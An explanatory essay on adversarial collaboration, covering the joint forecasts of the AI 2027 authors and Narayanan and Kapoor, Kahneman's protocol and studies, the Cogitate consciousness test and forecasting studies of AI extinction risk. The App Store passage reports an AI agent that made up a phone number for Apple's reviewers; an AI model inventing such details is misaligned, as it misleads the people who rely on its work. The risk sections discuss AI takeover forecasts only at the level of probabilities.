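The policy recommendations had no dates. Both sides wanted research on alignment, making AI behave in line with human values, and agreed that nobody had solved it. They opposed giving current AI autonomous control of critical systems such as nuclear weapons. They favoured independent audits, protection for whistleblowers, more technical expertise in government and wider use of AI in the economy. They also thought that rapid AI self-improvement in secret would be dangerous, however likely each side considered it.

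Much of this agreement predated the essay. In his reply, Alexander had already noted that both teams supported transparency rules and whistleblower protections, and called Narayanan and Kapoor "maybe 75% allies". The list also left out the harder policy questions. Narayanan and Kapoor had urged governments to reject nonproliferation, meaning attempts to limit who can have powerful AI, and Alexander had attacked that advice at length.

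### How the predictions look in late 2026

Results so far support the benchmark prediction. In November 2026, as thezvi reported, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3, the newest of those reasoning tests, with a set-up adapted to OpenAI's models, and 70.3% with the standard set-up. Leading models had scored below 1% when the test came out in March.

But this success does little to settle the dispute. Narayanan and Kapoor had said all along that benchmark scores are a poor guide to whether AI can do a job, while Kokotajlo's team treats some of them as important evidence. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* points out that people can expect equally fast benchmark progress and still disagree about when AI will match humans, because they disagree about what benchmarks measure.

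The two predictions about reliability are not due until 2029, and they are hard to prove wrong because they only describe what "may" happen. So far, the evidence suggests that the caution was justified. Narayanan's keynote described tests of models that three leading companies had released over about 24 months. The researchers measured whether an AI agent succeeds consistently on the same task, copes with small changes, detects its own failures, and avoids irreversible damage. Accuracy rose dramatically over the period, but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. An agent that succeeds every time on 70% of tasks is useful for those tasks, and much easier to use than an equally accurate agent with a 30% chance of failing at any task.

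A less tidy test had a similar result. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, in *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities*, asked an agent to build a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. It succeeded, but it forgot where it had stored the right login details and made up a phone number for Apple's reviewers. A human had to intervene over one of these errors. The agent was rather like the unreliable travel agent in the joint essay. However, Narayanan and Kapoor worked on both studies, and neither study shows what AI will be like in 2029.

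Of the joint essay's predictions, the one about science seems to have held up worst. OpenAI's AI solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, more than two years before the date in the essay. Its authors could say that mathematics is not science, or that humans chose the problem, but they had not made either exception beforehand. That July, Narayanan still thought AI was nowhere close to the flashes of insight behind great discoveries, though he allowed for possible counterexamples in narrow areas of mathematics.

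The agreement that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029 has also weakened. In the joint essay, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen gave medians of 2030, 2035 and 2033, and said they only barely agreed with the statement. The AI Futures Project's forecasts moved earlier in 2026, and by November its forecasters thought a Superhuman AI Researcher would likely arrive in 2027. They expect strong AGI, a different milestone, to follow fairly quickly.

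### Whether anyone changed their mind

There is little sign that the joint essay changed anyone's forecast. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen had all moved their medians later since *AI 2027* appeared, from 2028 in Kokotajlo's case and 2031 in Larsen's, but they attributed the change to events and to improvements in their timelines model. Without that change, Kokotajlo could not have signed the statement about 2029. The agreement about 2029 was therefore partly new, but it came from other evidence and may have lasted only a few months.

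Narayanan and Kapoor's position is harder to determine. They wrote in the joint essay that for at least 50 years there would be many jobs in which humans outperform the best AI, a more definite claim than Alexander had been able to get from them. In their earlier guide they had called the field "nowhere close" to recursive self-improvement, but by July 2026 Narayanan was telling an audience that it was achievable in the lab. This may be mostly a change of definition, since his definition now ranged from an AI that automatically tests small changes to its own design, which would be little more than an old technique, to one that replaces the creativity of every AI researcher in the world.

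The people at the workshop did change their view of each other. They had expected to disagree about the next few years and found that they mostly didn't. Critics who know this can stop arguing about next year's benchmarks. But their long-range views did not converge. When Hard Fork (2026), a technology podcast, hosted Kapoor and Kokotajlo on stage in June 2026, Kapoor still argued that AI would diffuse gradually, and Kokotajlo that an unprecedented acceleration was imminent.

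### A test that only one side ran

Carlini brought the two sides together and drafted the text, but he had no agreed test to oversee, as an arbiter would in an adversarial collaboration. A reader commenting under the essay asked what evidence from the next two or three years would most change each side's mind. Narayanan and Kapoor came closest to answering this in the essay when they said that strong AGI within a decade would mean their view had failed or stopped being useful. That is a real commitment, but no one could apply it until the argument was over. Kokotajlo's team named no result that would count against its view.

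The essay ended with a promise to keep working together on measurements that could distinguish the two futures. In 2026 Narayanan and Kapoor helped launch CRUX, a project of 17 researchers with varied expectations about AI, but none of *AI 2027*'s authors was among them. In July a CRUX team tested whether AI agents can do open-ended AI research, a question close to the one Alexander had called the key disagreement.

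Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, took the central questions from two unpublished research papers. They gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 six days and $3,000 of model use for each question, then had researchers from the original papers grade the results as conference reviewers. The agent did all the engineering without human help, including hundreds of experiments, but its papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. It tested reasonable ideas on small or artificial datasets, gave up on the ambitious ones within ten hours, and answered criticism by adding caveats. GPT-5.6 Sol failed in much the same ways on one of the questions.

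Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written what they were reading. But the team did compare the results with what about a dozen survey respondents had expected, as a formal procedure would. Nine of 11 had wrongly expected the agents to get stuck in errors they could not fix. Ten of 12 had expected them to take shortcuts that a skilled researcher would avoid, and Kirgis and colleagues judged this prediction correct.

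Kokotajlo's team made no such commitment, and the result fits both accounts. Narayanan and Kapoor can point to the agents' poor judgment, while the *AI 2027* team can point to the engineering, since it forecasts that AI will automate coding before the rest of research. For the test to count against either side, both teams would have had to agree beforehand on what score, by what date, would be a surprise.

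## Adversarial collaboration in psychology and neuroscience

Agreeing beforehand on what would count against each side helps, but it does not guarantee that anyone will change their mind. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman discovered this while working with his wife, Anne Treisman, also a psychologist. He later named and promoted adversarial collaboration, and designed its best-known protocol with failures like theirs in mind.

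### Fifteen extra IQ points

In *Adversarial Collaboration*, a lecture for the website Edge, Kahneman recalled that he and Treisman disagreed about the role of attention in a visual effect they were studying together. They had nine months before a conference, so they decided to find out who was right. Kahneman would design an experiment and get Treisman to agree that the result he expected would contradict her theory. The result would come out as he predicted, and within minutes she would find a plausible way to fit it to her theory. After several rounds, Treisman designed a test of Kahneman's view. The result went against him, and he explained it away too. Neither changed their mind, and they took eight more years to publish the work.

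Kahneman called this the "15 IQ point benefit", because people seem to become cleverer when they have an unwelcome result to explain. He thought they offered these explanations in good faith. Before an experiment, a theorist reasons forwards from the theory to what should happen. Some small extra assumption might reconcile the theory with the opposite result, but it is hard to find in advance, so the theorist provisionally accepts the test as fair. Once the result is in, the theorist can work backwards from it, which makes such an assumption much easier to find. The theorist then feels that the only mistake was thinking the experiment would prove anything.

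Kahneman still preferred joint experiments to what he called "angry science", the usual exchange of critique, reply and rejoinder. In his experience, critics caricatured a position, refuted the weakest argument in the caricature and declared victory, and hardly anyone conceded anything. Compared with the exchanges he described, the argument over the *AI 2027* timelines model went unusually well.

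### The protocol

Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman (2001), in *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, set out eight steps for people who want to settle a dispute through joint research:

1. A scholar who feels like writing a critique considers proposing a joint study instead. If the disagreement is deep, or the two laboratories work very differently, they ask a colleague whom both trust to be the arbiter and to collect the data.
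2. The adversaries agree on the details of an initial study. Each tries to name results that would change their mind at least somewhat, and says how they would interpret results they don't expect. The arbiter writes all this down.
3. If they disagree about somebody's unpublished data, the initial study includes a replication that both accept.
4. Everyone accepts in advance that the initial study will be inconclusive. Each side may then propose one more experiment.
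5. They agree to publish a single article together. The arbiter can write the introduction, the results and the conclusions that both sides accept. If they still disagree, each adversary adds a separate discussion, and the arbiter enforces a length limit.
6. The arbiter controls the data, and may publish with one adversary if the other stops cooperating.
7. They work to deadlines, because delay breeds discord.
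8. The arbiter has the casting vote on where to publish, and they warn the journal's editors that requests for major revisions could be impossible to meet.

The written record in step 2 stops people from misremembering what they predicted. They can still think of a new explanation for a result they dislike, but step 4 requires them to turn that objection into an experiment that could also fail.

Kahneman had drafted an earlier version of these steps, and after the study the three revised it to include what would have made their own experience better. He recalled the collaboration as long and sometimes quite unpleasant, because he and his opponent both wanted to win and did not entirely trust each other.

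### Linda and the word "and"

The dispute was about a famous psychology finding by Kahneman and his long-time collaborator Amos Tversky. They described a woman called Linda, who was outspoken and very bright, had studied philosophy and cared about social justice. Most people judged it more probable that Linda was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement than that she was a bank teller. This is impossible, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Psychologists call this error a conjunction effect. Kahneman and Tversky's explanation was that people judge probability by resemblance, and Linda resembles a feminist bank teller more than she resembles a typical bank teller.

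Other psychologists found that the error often went away when they asked about frequencies, such as how many out of 200 women like Linda are bank tellers. Kahneman and Tversky replied that the error came back if each person saw only one of the two descriptions. On average, people asked for the number of "bank tellers and active feminists" gave a higher estimate than a separate group asked for the number of "bank tellers".

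Ralph Hertwig, then at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development in Berlin, thought the word "and" might explain the error. Somebody who invites "friends and colleagues" to a party invites both groups, not just the people who belong to both. If participants read "bank tellers and active feminists" this way, their higher estimates were logical. Hertwig tested the idea on students in Munich, with 30 in each group. Out of 1,000 women like Linda, they estimated on average that 132 were bank tellers and 337 were "bank tellers and active feminists". The average estimate for "bank tellers who are active in the feminist movement" was 125, so the clearer wording removed the error.

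Kahneman accepted that "and" could be ambiguous, but doubted that his participants had misread it. He also thought "who are" gave participants too strong a hint. Hertwig then suggested a compromise, "bank tellers and are active in the feminist movement". They could test their disagreement with this wording because Hertwig expected it to eliminate the error and Kahneman expected the error to survive. Both expected "who are" to eliminate it. Barbara Mellers, the arbiter, collected the data.

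The table gives the average estimates of how many out of 100 women like Linda fit each phrase. Different people judged each phrase, and "fillers" were other categories, such as schoolteachers, that they judged alongside it.

| Phrase | Experiment 1: one filler | Experiment 2: no fillers | Experiment 3: five fillers, ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank tellers | 24.6 | 21.4 | 14.3 |
| "and" | 39.9 | 30.4 | 26.4 |
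| "and are" | 40.2 | 21.8 | 22.8 |
| "who are" | 34.6 | 23.1 | not tested |

Kahneman was right about "and are" in the first experiment. But "who are" also produced the error, contrary to the prediction they shared. A parallel story about a man called James produced no error with any wording, which neither had foreseen.

Hertwig suspected that the filler was distorting the estimates and proposed an experiment without one. This time the results matched his original predictions, with the error appearing for "and" and vanishing for the clearer phrases. Kahneman said this completely surprised him. He suspected that people think more analytically about a single item, and proposed an experiment with more fillers and an instruction to rank them. The error returned with both "and" and "and are", for Linda and for James.

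Kahneman and Hertwig agreed that fillers make people compare categories and that comparison makes the error more likely, but they disagreed about why. Kahneman thought comparison encouraged people to picture a typical feminist bank teller and judge by resemblance. He considered the ambiguity explanation "conclusively rejected" by the experiments with fillers. Hertwig noted that the estimate for "and are" was nearly the same in the experiments with no fillers and with five, while the estimate for plain bank tellers fell from 21.4 to 14.3. He argued that an experimenter could make the error appear or disappear by choosing the right fillers. He agreed that ambiguity had mattered less than he had thought, but said it was too early to rule out any role for it when people compare categories.

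Hertwig's reading of the numbers is fair, but the numbers don't settle the matter, because the experiment with five fillers also used students at a different university and asked them to rank the categories. Any of these changes could have lowered the estimate. Kahneman's explanation at least led to further predictions. For example, the error should return without fillers if participants are distracted, and should shrink if they have to read the items aloud.

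Mellers and colleagues wrote that they still disagreed, but Hertwig and Kahneman had each narrowed their claims. Hertwig now said ambiguity was only one cause of the error, and Kahneman said he had not known all the conditions under which people stop judging by resemblance. More importantly, they had found that the fillers mattered, which neither had set out to test.

Kahneman's other collaborations had similarly untidy results. He had claimed that people regret things they did more than things they failed to do, but two friends, Thomas Gilovich and Victoria Medvec, found that old people mostly regret what they never did. Kahneman answered that such regret was wistful and not very painful. In a joint experiment, the three found that it was mostly wistful but could also be intense. He later spent six or seven years working with Gary Klein, a psychologist who admires expert intuition, which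 Kahneman distrusted. They agreed on three conditions for trusting an expert's intuition, but their basic attitudes to experts stayed just as different.

The messy results disappointed Kahneman at first, but he came to see them as desirable. Researchers tend to choose experiments they expect to favour their own theory, often without noticing. An opponent pushes for experiments that might contradict that theory, so both sides discover weaknesses that neither would have found alone.

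### A dispute that did end in agreement

A much tidier case concerned whether money makes people happier. In 2010, Kahneman and the economist Angus Deaton analysed more than 450,000 responses to an American survey that asked questions such as whether people had felt happy for much of the previous day. They found that average happiness rose with income up to about $75,000 a year and then stopped rising. In 2021, Matthew Killingsworth of the University of Pennsylvania reported that happiness kept rising well beyond $200,000. He had prompted 33,391 employed adults on their phones, usually several times a day, to rate how they felt on a continuous scale.

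According to *Income and emotional well-being* (Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers, 2023), Killingsworth and Kahneman agreed before looking for an answer that they had tried to measure the same thing and that Killingsworth's method was better. Kahneman therefore accepted that average happiness keeps rising with income. Killingsworth accepted that the levelling-off was real and that a good enough study should reproduce it. They then had to work out how both patterns could be present in the same data.

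They guessed that the levelling-off applied only to an unhappy minority. To check, they looked in Killingsworth's data at different points in the distribution of happiness at each income level, instead of just the average. At the 15th percentile, where 15% of people with that income are less happy, happiness rose more than five times as steeply below $100,000 as above it, where the slope was statistically indistinguishable from zero. At the 30th percentile the slope barely changed, and at the 85th it became steeper above $100,000, which nobody had expected. The flattening among the least happy people and the steepening among the happiest roughly cancelled out, so average happiness rose steadily.

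The reanalysis also showed how each earlier study had gone wrong. Kahneman and Deaton's survey questions were too easy to answer positively. People with high incomes scored 89% of the maximum on the positive questions, so the survey distinguished unhappy people from the rest but not fairly happy people from very happy ones. Killingsworth and colleagues compare it to a memory test that any healthy person passes, which can detect dementia but not talent. Kahneman and Deaton had therefore measured unhappiness, although they described it as happiness. Killingsworth's data were good enough to show the levelling-off, but he missed it because he looked only at averages.

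This dispute was easier to resolve than the one about Linda, because both original findings could be true once Kahneman narrowed the scope of his, and a detailed dataset that both men trusted already existed. Each had to admit an error in his analysis, but neither had to give up a theory of how the mind works. They acknowledged that they were also lucky, because the two studies matched more closely than social scientists can usually expect. Deaton, who made the 2010 claim with Kahneman, took no part, so the agreement does not cover him.

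Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers' collaboration also didn't make everything they agreed on correct. Their article said that the suffering of the unhappy group diminishes as income rises to $100,000 "but very little beyond that". Rohrer and Wenz (2024), in *Inappropriate causal assumptions underlie Killingsworth, Kahneman, and Mellers' conclusions*, objected that the data do not show this. The analysis didn't account for other differences between rich and poor people that might affect their happiness. The least happy people earning $80,000 are also not the same people as the least happy earning $200,000. If a pay rise helped some unhappy people a lot while others slipped down to take their places, the bottom of the distribution could stay flat even though money had relieved a lot of misery.

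Killingsworth and colleagues had said that they were only describing associations. Their explanation of the two datasets still holds as a description after the criticism, but the claim about what money does for unhappy people does not hold without more evidence. Two adversaries will scrutinise whatever they disagree about, but neither has much reason to attack an assumption they share, and in this case outsiders had to challenge one.

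### Two theories of consciousness

The largest adversarial collaboration so far compared two theories of how the brain produces conscious experience. According to global neuronal workspace theory, whose leading proponent is the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene, we become conscious of something when a network broadcasts it across the brain. The prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, is especially important in this network. Integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi proposed, identifies consciousness with a network's power to influence itself as a unified whole. Its supporters think the relevant network is mainly towards the back of the brain.

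*Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of the project, known as Cogitate. Supporters of both theories helped design the experiment. Before seeing any results, they and neutral researchers published the predictions, the criteria for passing or failing, and how they would interpret each outcome. Neutral teams then collected and analysed the data.

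The 256 participants looked at faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes while watching for a few targets. Each image stayed on the screen for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. The researchers recorded brain activity with fMRI in 120 people, with magnetic sensors in 102, and with electrodes inside the brains of 34 epilepsy patients. All the images were easy to see, so theorists could not blame a failed prediction on participants barely noticing them.

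| Question | Integrated information theory | Global neuronal workspace theory |
|---|---|---|
| Where does brain activity reveal what a person is seeing? | Predicted the back of the brain, with the front adding nothing. This held. | Predicted the prefrontal cortex as well. This held for the type of image, but mostly failed for which way it faced. |
| What happens while the image stays in view? | Predicted sustained activity at the back. This passed, although information about which way a face was turned faded after half a second. | Predicted a burst at the front when the image appears and another when it disappears. The second burst was missing. |
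| Which areas synchronise? | Predicted sustained synchrony among areas at the back. This failed. | Predicted brief synchrony between the front and areas that recognise faces or objects. This failed on the agreed measure, but an exploratory measure found it. |

The missing burst was the worst result for workspace theory. None of the 655 prefrontal electrodes analyzed showed the predicted pattern, although the same method found it in ten electrodes elsewhere in the brain. A looser search found one prefrontal electrode, but it responded earlier than the theory predicted. A viewer's experience changes when an image disappears and leaves a blank screen, so a workspace that broadcasts conscious experience should have registered the change somehow.

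For integrated information theory, the biggest problem was the lack of sustained synchrony, because according to the theory, connections within the network determine what a person experiences. This failure is a little easier to excuse because only 12 electrodes were in the early visual areas that the prediction concerned, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex. But the theory's success on sustained activity was not especially impressive. Activity at only 25 of 657 electrodes at the back of the brain tracked how long the image stayed on screen. The theory passed because the agreed rules required the pattern for just one feature of the image.

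### How the theorists and their critics responded

In his lecture, Kahneman said that theorists in these projects had to promise to take unfavourable results seriously, and predicted that they would break that promise. That seems too harsh for Cogitate, but neither camp gave up its theory. Ferrante and colleagues let each side interpret the results in its own way and refused to declare a winner. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* (Svet and Perera Molligoda Arachchige, 2026) reports that workspace theorists have since published their own reading of the data. Supporters of both theories have also continued to test them together. Tononi and the workspace theorist Lionel Naccache co-wrote *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026), a new plan for experiments on monkeys and mice.

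Each theory has an abstract core, about broadcasting or integrated information, and a separate claim about where in the brain this happens. The experiment tested the claims about location because nobody knows how to test the cores directly. As Ferrante and colleagues had pointed out, a theorist can therefore legitimately revise the claim about location and keep the theory. In Nautilus' *Inside the Big Bet on Consciousness* (2025), the neuroscientist Anil Seth called this a pity, but necessary if such different theories are to be compared at all.

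Christof Koch did concede a bet he made in 1998, before he became a leading supporter of integrated information theory. He had bet the philosopher David Chalmers a crate of wine that scientists would locate the seat of consciousness in the brain within 25 years, and he handed over the wine on stage in 2023. The loss was hard to explain away because the bet had a deadline and an outcome that other people could judge. Losing also didn't require Koch to abandon the theory.

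The fiercest reaction came from people who had not taken part. The project's leaders announced the results in June 2023 and submitted them to *Nature*. The New York Times (2025) reports that Hakwan Lau, a neuroscientist with his own theory of consciousness, reviewed the paper for the journal and doubted that it meaningfully tested either theory. He posted his review online in August, and in September he and 123 other experts published an open letter calling integrated information theory pseudoscience. They objected that the theory implied even plants might be slightly conscious, and that Cogitate had not tested its fundamental claims. Tononi and his colleagues later replied that the letter "had much fervor and little fact".

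The critics were right about the limits of the experiment, although the consortium had acknowledged most of them. Another signatory, the psychologist Joel Snyder, argued that other theories could have generated the same predictions. This is partly true, because some rival theories also expect the prefrontal cortex to represent what a person sees, so the weak results there count against them too. The charge of pseudoscience is harder to defend. Tononi's side agreed in advance on a result that would count against its theory, and then got that result. Most theories of consciousness have not been put to such a risky test. Seth and a colleague also thought the charge was unwarranted, though they criticised Tononi's defence too.

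An adversarial collaboration binds only the people who join it. Lau and the other critics had never accepted the test as fair, so they had no reason to accept the outcome. Including every rival would be impractical. A 2021 survey counted 29 theories of consciousness, which makes 406 possible pairs, and testing this one pair took seven years from the first plans to publication. *Methodological issues in consciousness research* raises the same practical problem, and adds that a project lasting years may not eliminate any theory if its supporters can revise it afterwards.

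### What participants say about changing their minds

Less famous cases than these might have gone differently. For *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) contacted 87 people who had taken part in 18 projects. Twenty-nine people from 13 projects answered, including three arbiters. When asked whether they or their adversary had changed their beliefs, about 34% reported some change, 24% reported none and 41% gave answers that the researchers classed as complicated. Typical complicated answers were that each theory had "evolved a bit", or that the project had shown when each side's intuition holds.

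None of the 29 respondents said that the results favoured their opponent, and five complained that their opponent had not moved far enough, given the evidence. Either few projects produced a clear winner, or losers were less willing to reply, or they did not think they had lost. Isch and colleagues consider all these explanations but cannot determine which are correct. One experienced arbiter favoured the most charitable explanation, saying that the results so far had not warranted a complete change of mind because both sides had usually exaggerated beforehand.

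The sample probably makes the method look more effective than it is. Every respondent came from a project that had led to a publication or was close to one. The researchers knew of one collaboration that had broken down, but nobody from it replied, and others probably failed without being recorded. The 34% represents only ten people. Among everyone contacted, the true share could be anywhere from 11%, if none of the 58 who didn't answer had updated, to 78%, if all of them had. The answers also rely on memory, since nobody had recorded the participants' beliefs before and after.

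The survey is better evidence that the process is bearable. When asked about personal conflict, respondents most often reported none. Most found the work harder than an ordinary project but thought the result was better, and 27 of the 29 would do it again, though nine of them only under the right conditions. People who had a miserable time may well have ignored the survey, but the responses show that collaborating with an opponent need not be as unpleasant as Kahneman and Hertwig sometimes found it.

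### Refinement instead of conversion

Kahneman and several of the people surveyed thought that counting conversions was the wrong way to judge the method. Most theories in psychology hold only in some conditions, so a good experiment will usually show both sides where their claims stop being true. Kahneman borrowed a distinction from the philosopher Imre Lakatos. After an unexpected result, supporters can improve a theory so that it explains more, or they can patch it defensively. Eventually everyone except perhaps the supporters can see which they are doing. Seth similarly said of Cogitate that the rest of the field might change its views even if the theorists never did.

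This has happened at least once, though not through an adversarial collaboration. Kahneman had championed research on behavioural priming, including a famous study in which thinking about old age made people walk more slowly. When other researchers failed to reproduce much of this work, the original researchers did not concede. But by Kahneman's account, everyone now knows that a graduate student would be unwise to build a career on it. Kahneman publicly retracted a chapter on the subject, then noticed he couldn't name any important opinion that had changed as a result.

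Refinement is therefore a reasonable goal for theories like these, and the conjunction study achieved it. But almost any disappointed theorist can claim that a result has added nuance, and some of the 41% who gave complicated answers may have been doing that. A refinement is worth more if it leads to a new prediction that could fail, as Kahneman's explanation of the fillers did. Refinement is less useful when people disagree about a date or a probability. If one forecaster expects an event by 2030 and another by 2060, they may both learn something from a joint study, but anyone planning for the event still needs to know whether the forecasters changed their estimates.

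INTREPID, another adversarial collaboration on consciousness, partly measures this. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness* (Robinson, Corcoran and colleagues, 2025) describes one of its experiments, in which a stationary target seems to vanish because of a moving pattern around it. Participants either move their eyes towards the hidden target, or keep still while the display moves so that their eyes receive the same input. Proponents of one theory confidently predict that people will see the target again sooner when they actively look for it. Proponents of the two rival theories predict either the same result or no difference, with less confidence. The theorists have registered how confident they are in each prediction, so that the team can later combine all the results in a single statistical comparison.

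How confidently a theory predicts a result affects how much the result counts for or against it. Suppose one theory gives an effect a 95% chance and a rival gives it 60%. If the effect appears, the evidence favours the confident theory by 95 to 60, or about 1.6 to 1. If it doesn't appear, the evidence favours the rival by 40 to 5, or 8 to 1. Everyone can see before the experiment that a failed prediction would hurt the confident theory much more than a successful one would help it. Its supporters can still dispute the set-up afterwards, but they can't pretend that the prediction was tentative.

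Robinson and colleagues were still collecting data when they published the plan in December 2025. Their scheme records how strongly each theory predicts a result, but not how strongly each theorist believes the theory. To measure a change of mind, someone would have to ask the theorists for the probability that the theory is true, both before and after the experiments. Isch and colleagues recommend surveys of this kind, and the Forecasting Research Institute collected such probabilities in its adversarial collaboration on AI risk.

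## Adversarial collaboration on AI risk

The Forecasting Research Institute has twice gathered people who disagree about whether AI will destroy humanity and recorded their probability estimates before and after they argued. It ran a large tournament in 2022 and a smaller, more intensive adversarial collaboration in 2023. The two sides ended both projects far apart. But the second project produced a way to calculate how much the answer to a question should narrow a disagreement, which helps explain why the two sides converged so little.

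### The 2022 tournament

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, 169 superforecasters and subject experts made forecasts about AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. Rose Hadshar, who wrote about the tournament with the Forecasting Research Institute, describes four stages of deliberation. The organisers rewarded persuasive arguments as well as accurate forecasts, so participants who disagreed with others had a reason to explain why.

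The incentives had little effect. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that after four months of discussion neither side had materially changed the other's views. The median expert put the chance of extinction from AI at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. For an AI catastrophe that need not kill everyone, the medians were 12% and 2.13%. Experts were more worried than superforecasters about every extinction risk in the tournament, but the gap was widest for AI.

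Some readers blamed the format. Scott Alexander suggested that many participants were new to the arguments about AI extinction, and that a couple of months, shared with a dozen other questions, was too little time for even a clever person to absorb them. Peter McCluskey, a participant, noticed no one there with substantial expertise in machine learning. If these critics were right, better-informed people with more time for a single question should have converged.

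### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried researchers

Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, tested this in April and May 2023. They recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had given AI extinction less than a 1% chance in the tournament and had explained their reasons well. The 11 members of the "concerned" group were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the study, had recommended many of them.

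All participants forecast whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This was defined as either human extinction or a collapse that, for at least a million years, kept the population below one million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year.

For eight weeks the participants argued on a private forum, where moderators intervened a few times when the tone became combative. Every two weeks, each participant also had a one-to-one video call with someone from the other group, in which the two summarised each other's views and then looked for cruxes. The sceptics had extra reading on AI risk and could question experts from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and a British government research agency.

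A joint experiment was impossible, so the participants looked for cruxes, questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers ought to change somebody's forecast. They and the researchers came up with about 250 ideas. The researchers turned the most promising into 33 questions to forecast in ten minutes each and four to forecast in about an hour each. For each crux, participants estimated how likely the event was and how likely a catastrophe would be if it happened. From those answers, the researchers calculated how likely a catastrophe would be if it did not happen.

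### Why the medians moved

| Probability of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Median at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Median at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Mean at the start | 0.54% | 28.4% |
| Mean at the end | 0.46% | 23.8% |
| Range at the end | 0.0001% to 2% | 2.4% to 55% |

The gap between the medians narrowed by five percentage points, but the arguments probably had little to do with it. The median of the 11 concerned participants' forecasts is the sixth-highest, and the same person held that place at the start and at the end. This person lowered their forecast from 25% to 20% because people had reacted to AI risk more seriously in the previous two months than expected. GPT-4 had just come out, and regulators and the public were paying attention. If this person had stayed at 25% and everyone else had moved as they did, the median would still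 have been 25%.

Five other concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised theirs. Two cited regulation or public attention, and one of them made the largest change, from 60% to 30%. A third, who went from 65% to 55%, credited the discussions with making it seem more likely that AI would take over without killing everyone, so this change was as much about what counts as a catastrophe as about the danger. A fourth had found that *Homo sapiens* was less to blame for the extinction of other human species than they had thought. The fifth gave no reason.

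Among the sceptics, five raised their forecasts, four lowered them, and one corrected a typing error. One of the five tripled a forecast, partly after rereading the definition and realising that it covered a slow collapse, then lowered it somewhat after working out that a $1 trillion economy implied that about 85% of the population had died. Another sceptic cut a forecast sharply without giving a reason, then doubled it because most people's were higher, and ended at a fifth of the starting value. The sceptics' mean moved slightly away from the concerned group's, mainly because the two most worried sceptics became less worried.

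Of the 22 people, 15 (68%) changed their forecast for a reason other than a typing error. That is a much higher share than the 34% of adversarial collaborators who reported a change of belief to Isch and colleagues, although a small change in a recorded probability is easier to detect than a remembered change of opinion. But people showed little tendency to move towards the other group's forecasts because of what that group said.

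### Four explanations for the disagreement

Rosenberg and colleagues considered whether the two groups had failed to understand each other, expected different things by 2030, expected different things in the long run, or disagreed about matters much broader than AI.

The researchers found little sign that the disagreement came from simple misunderstanding. When asked for the sceptics' best arguments, both groups said that extinction would need many things to go wrong, that killing everybody is hard, and that the case for danger is mostly theoretical. Both could also describe the concerned group's worries about fast progress, careless companies and the difficulty of giving AI safe goals. The report describes this evidence against misunderstanding as "moderate" in its summary but "strong" in its conclusion.

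"Moderate" seems right, because the median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31. That makes the study a fairly good test of whether sceptics would worry if they took the time to understand the arguments, but a weaker test of whether worried researchers would relax if they spent as long with thoughtful sceptics. Learning to list an opponent's arguments also takes less time than learning to see why the opponent finds them convincing.

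Differences over the next few years explained little of the gap, as the calculations below show. The long run mattered more. A participant suggested a survey of what people expected over the next thousand years, which counted several very bad outcomes: extinction, AI halving the human population, or typical well-being falling below 4 on a 10-point scale. These are the median probabilities:

| When AI causes one of these outcomes | Sceptics | Concerned |
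|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| Between 2100 and 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| Between 2200 and 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| Not in the next thousand years | 70% | 60% |

(The sceptics' figures add up to more than 100% because a different person can be in the middle of each row.)

The groups gave similar chances of AI eventually doing terrible harm, 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the concerned group. Both also thought AI would probably outperform humans at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100, with a median probability of 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the concerned group. But the sceptics thought that slow progress in robotics, the remaining mental tasks and decisions not to deploy AI widely could delay its dominance for centuries. Their median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, compared with 2045 for the concerned group.

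The groups nearly agreed on the total risk, but they had different disasters in mind, so their agreement doesn't show which danger to work on or how soon. The sceptics mostly feared a miserable world before 2100, with a median forecast of 4% for one that people create by misusing AI and 2.5% for one that AI creates without anyone intending it. They put the chance of AI deliberately killing everyone at 0.02%, while the concerned group put it at 12%.

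A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's online summary objected to the emphasis on extinction, which they thought perhaps five times less likely than an extremely bad outcome from AI. They also couldn't tell whether humans deferring to trustworthy AI advisers would count as AI displacing them. Both complaints are fair, and the definition did matter, since two participants revised their forecasts because of the wording. But the definition cannot account for most of the gap. When the researchers asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, the medians were still 1% and 32%.

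The two groups disagreed most deeply about where to start. Sceptics tended to list what would have to go wrong for humanity to die out and multiply the probabilities, while concerned participants tended to list what would have to go right for humanity to survive. With four independent steps at 50% each, the sceptics' method gives a 6% chance of extinction and the concerned group's gives 94%. Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence. They disagreed about which claim was extraordinary, that AI would kill everyone or that humans would survive alongside something much cleverer, and no forecasting question about 2030 directly addresses that disagreement.

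### How to measure a crux

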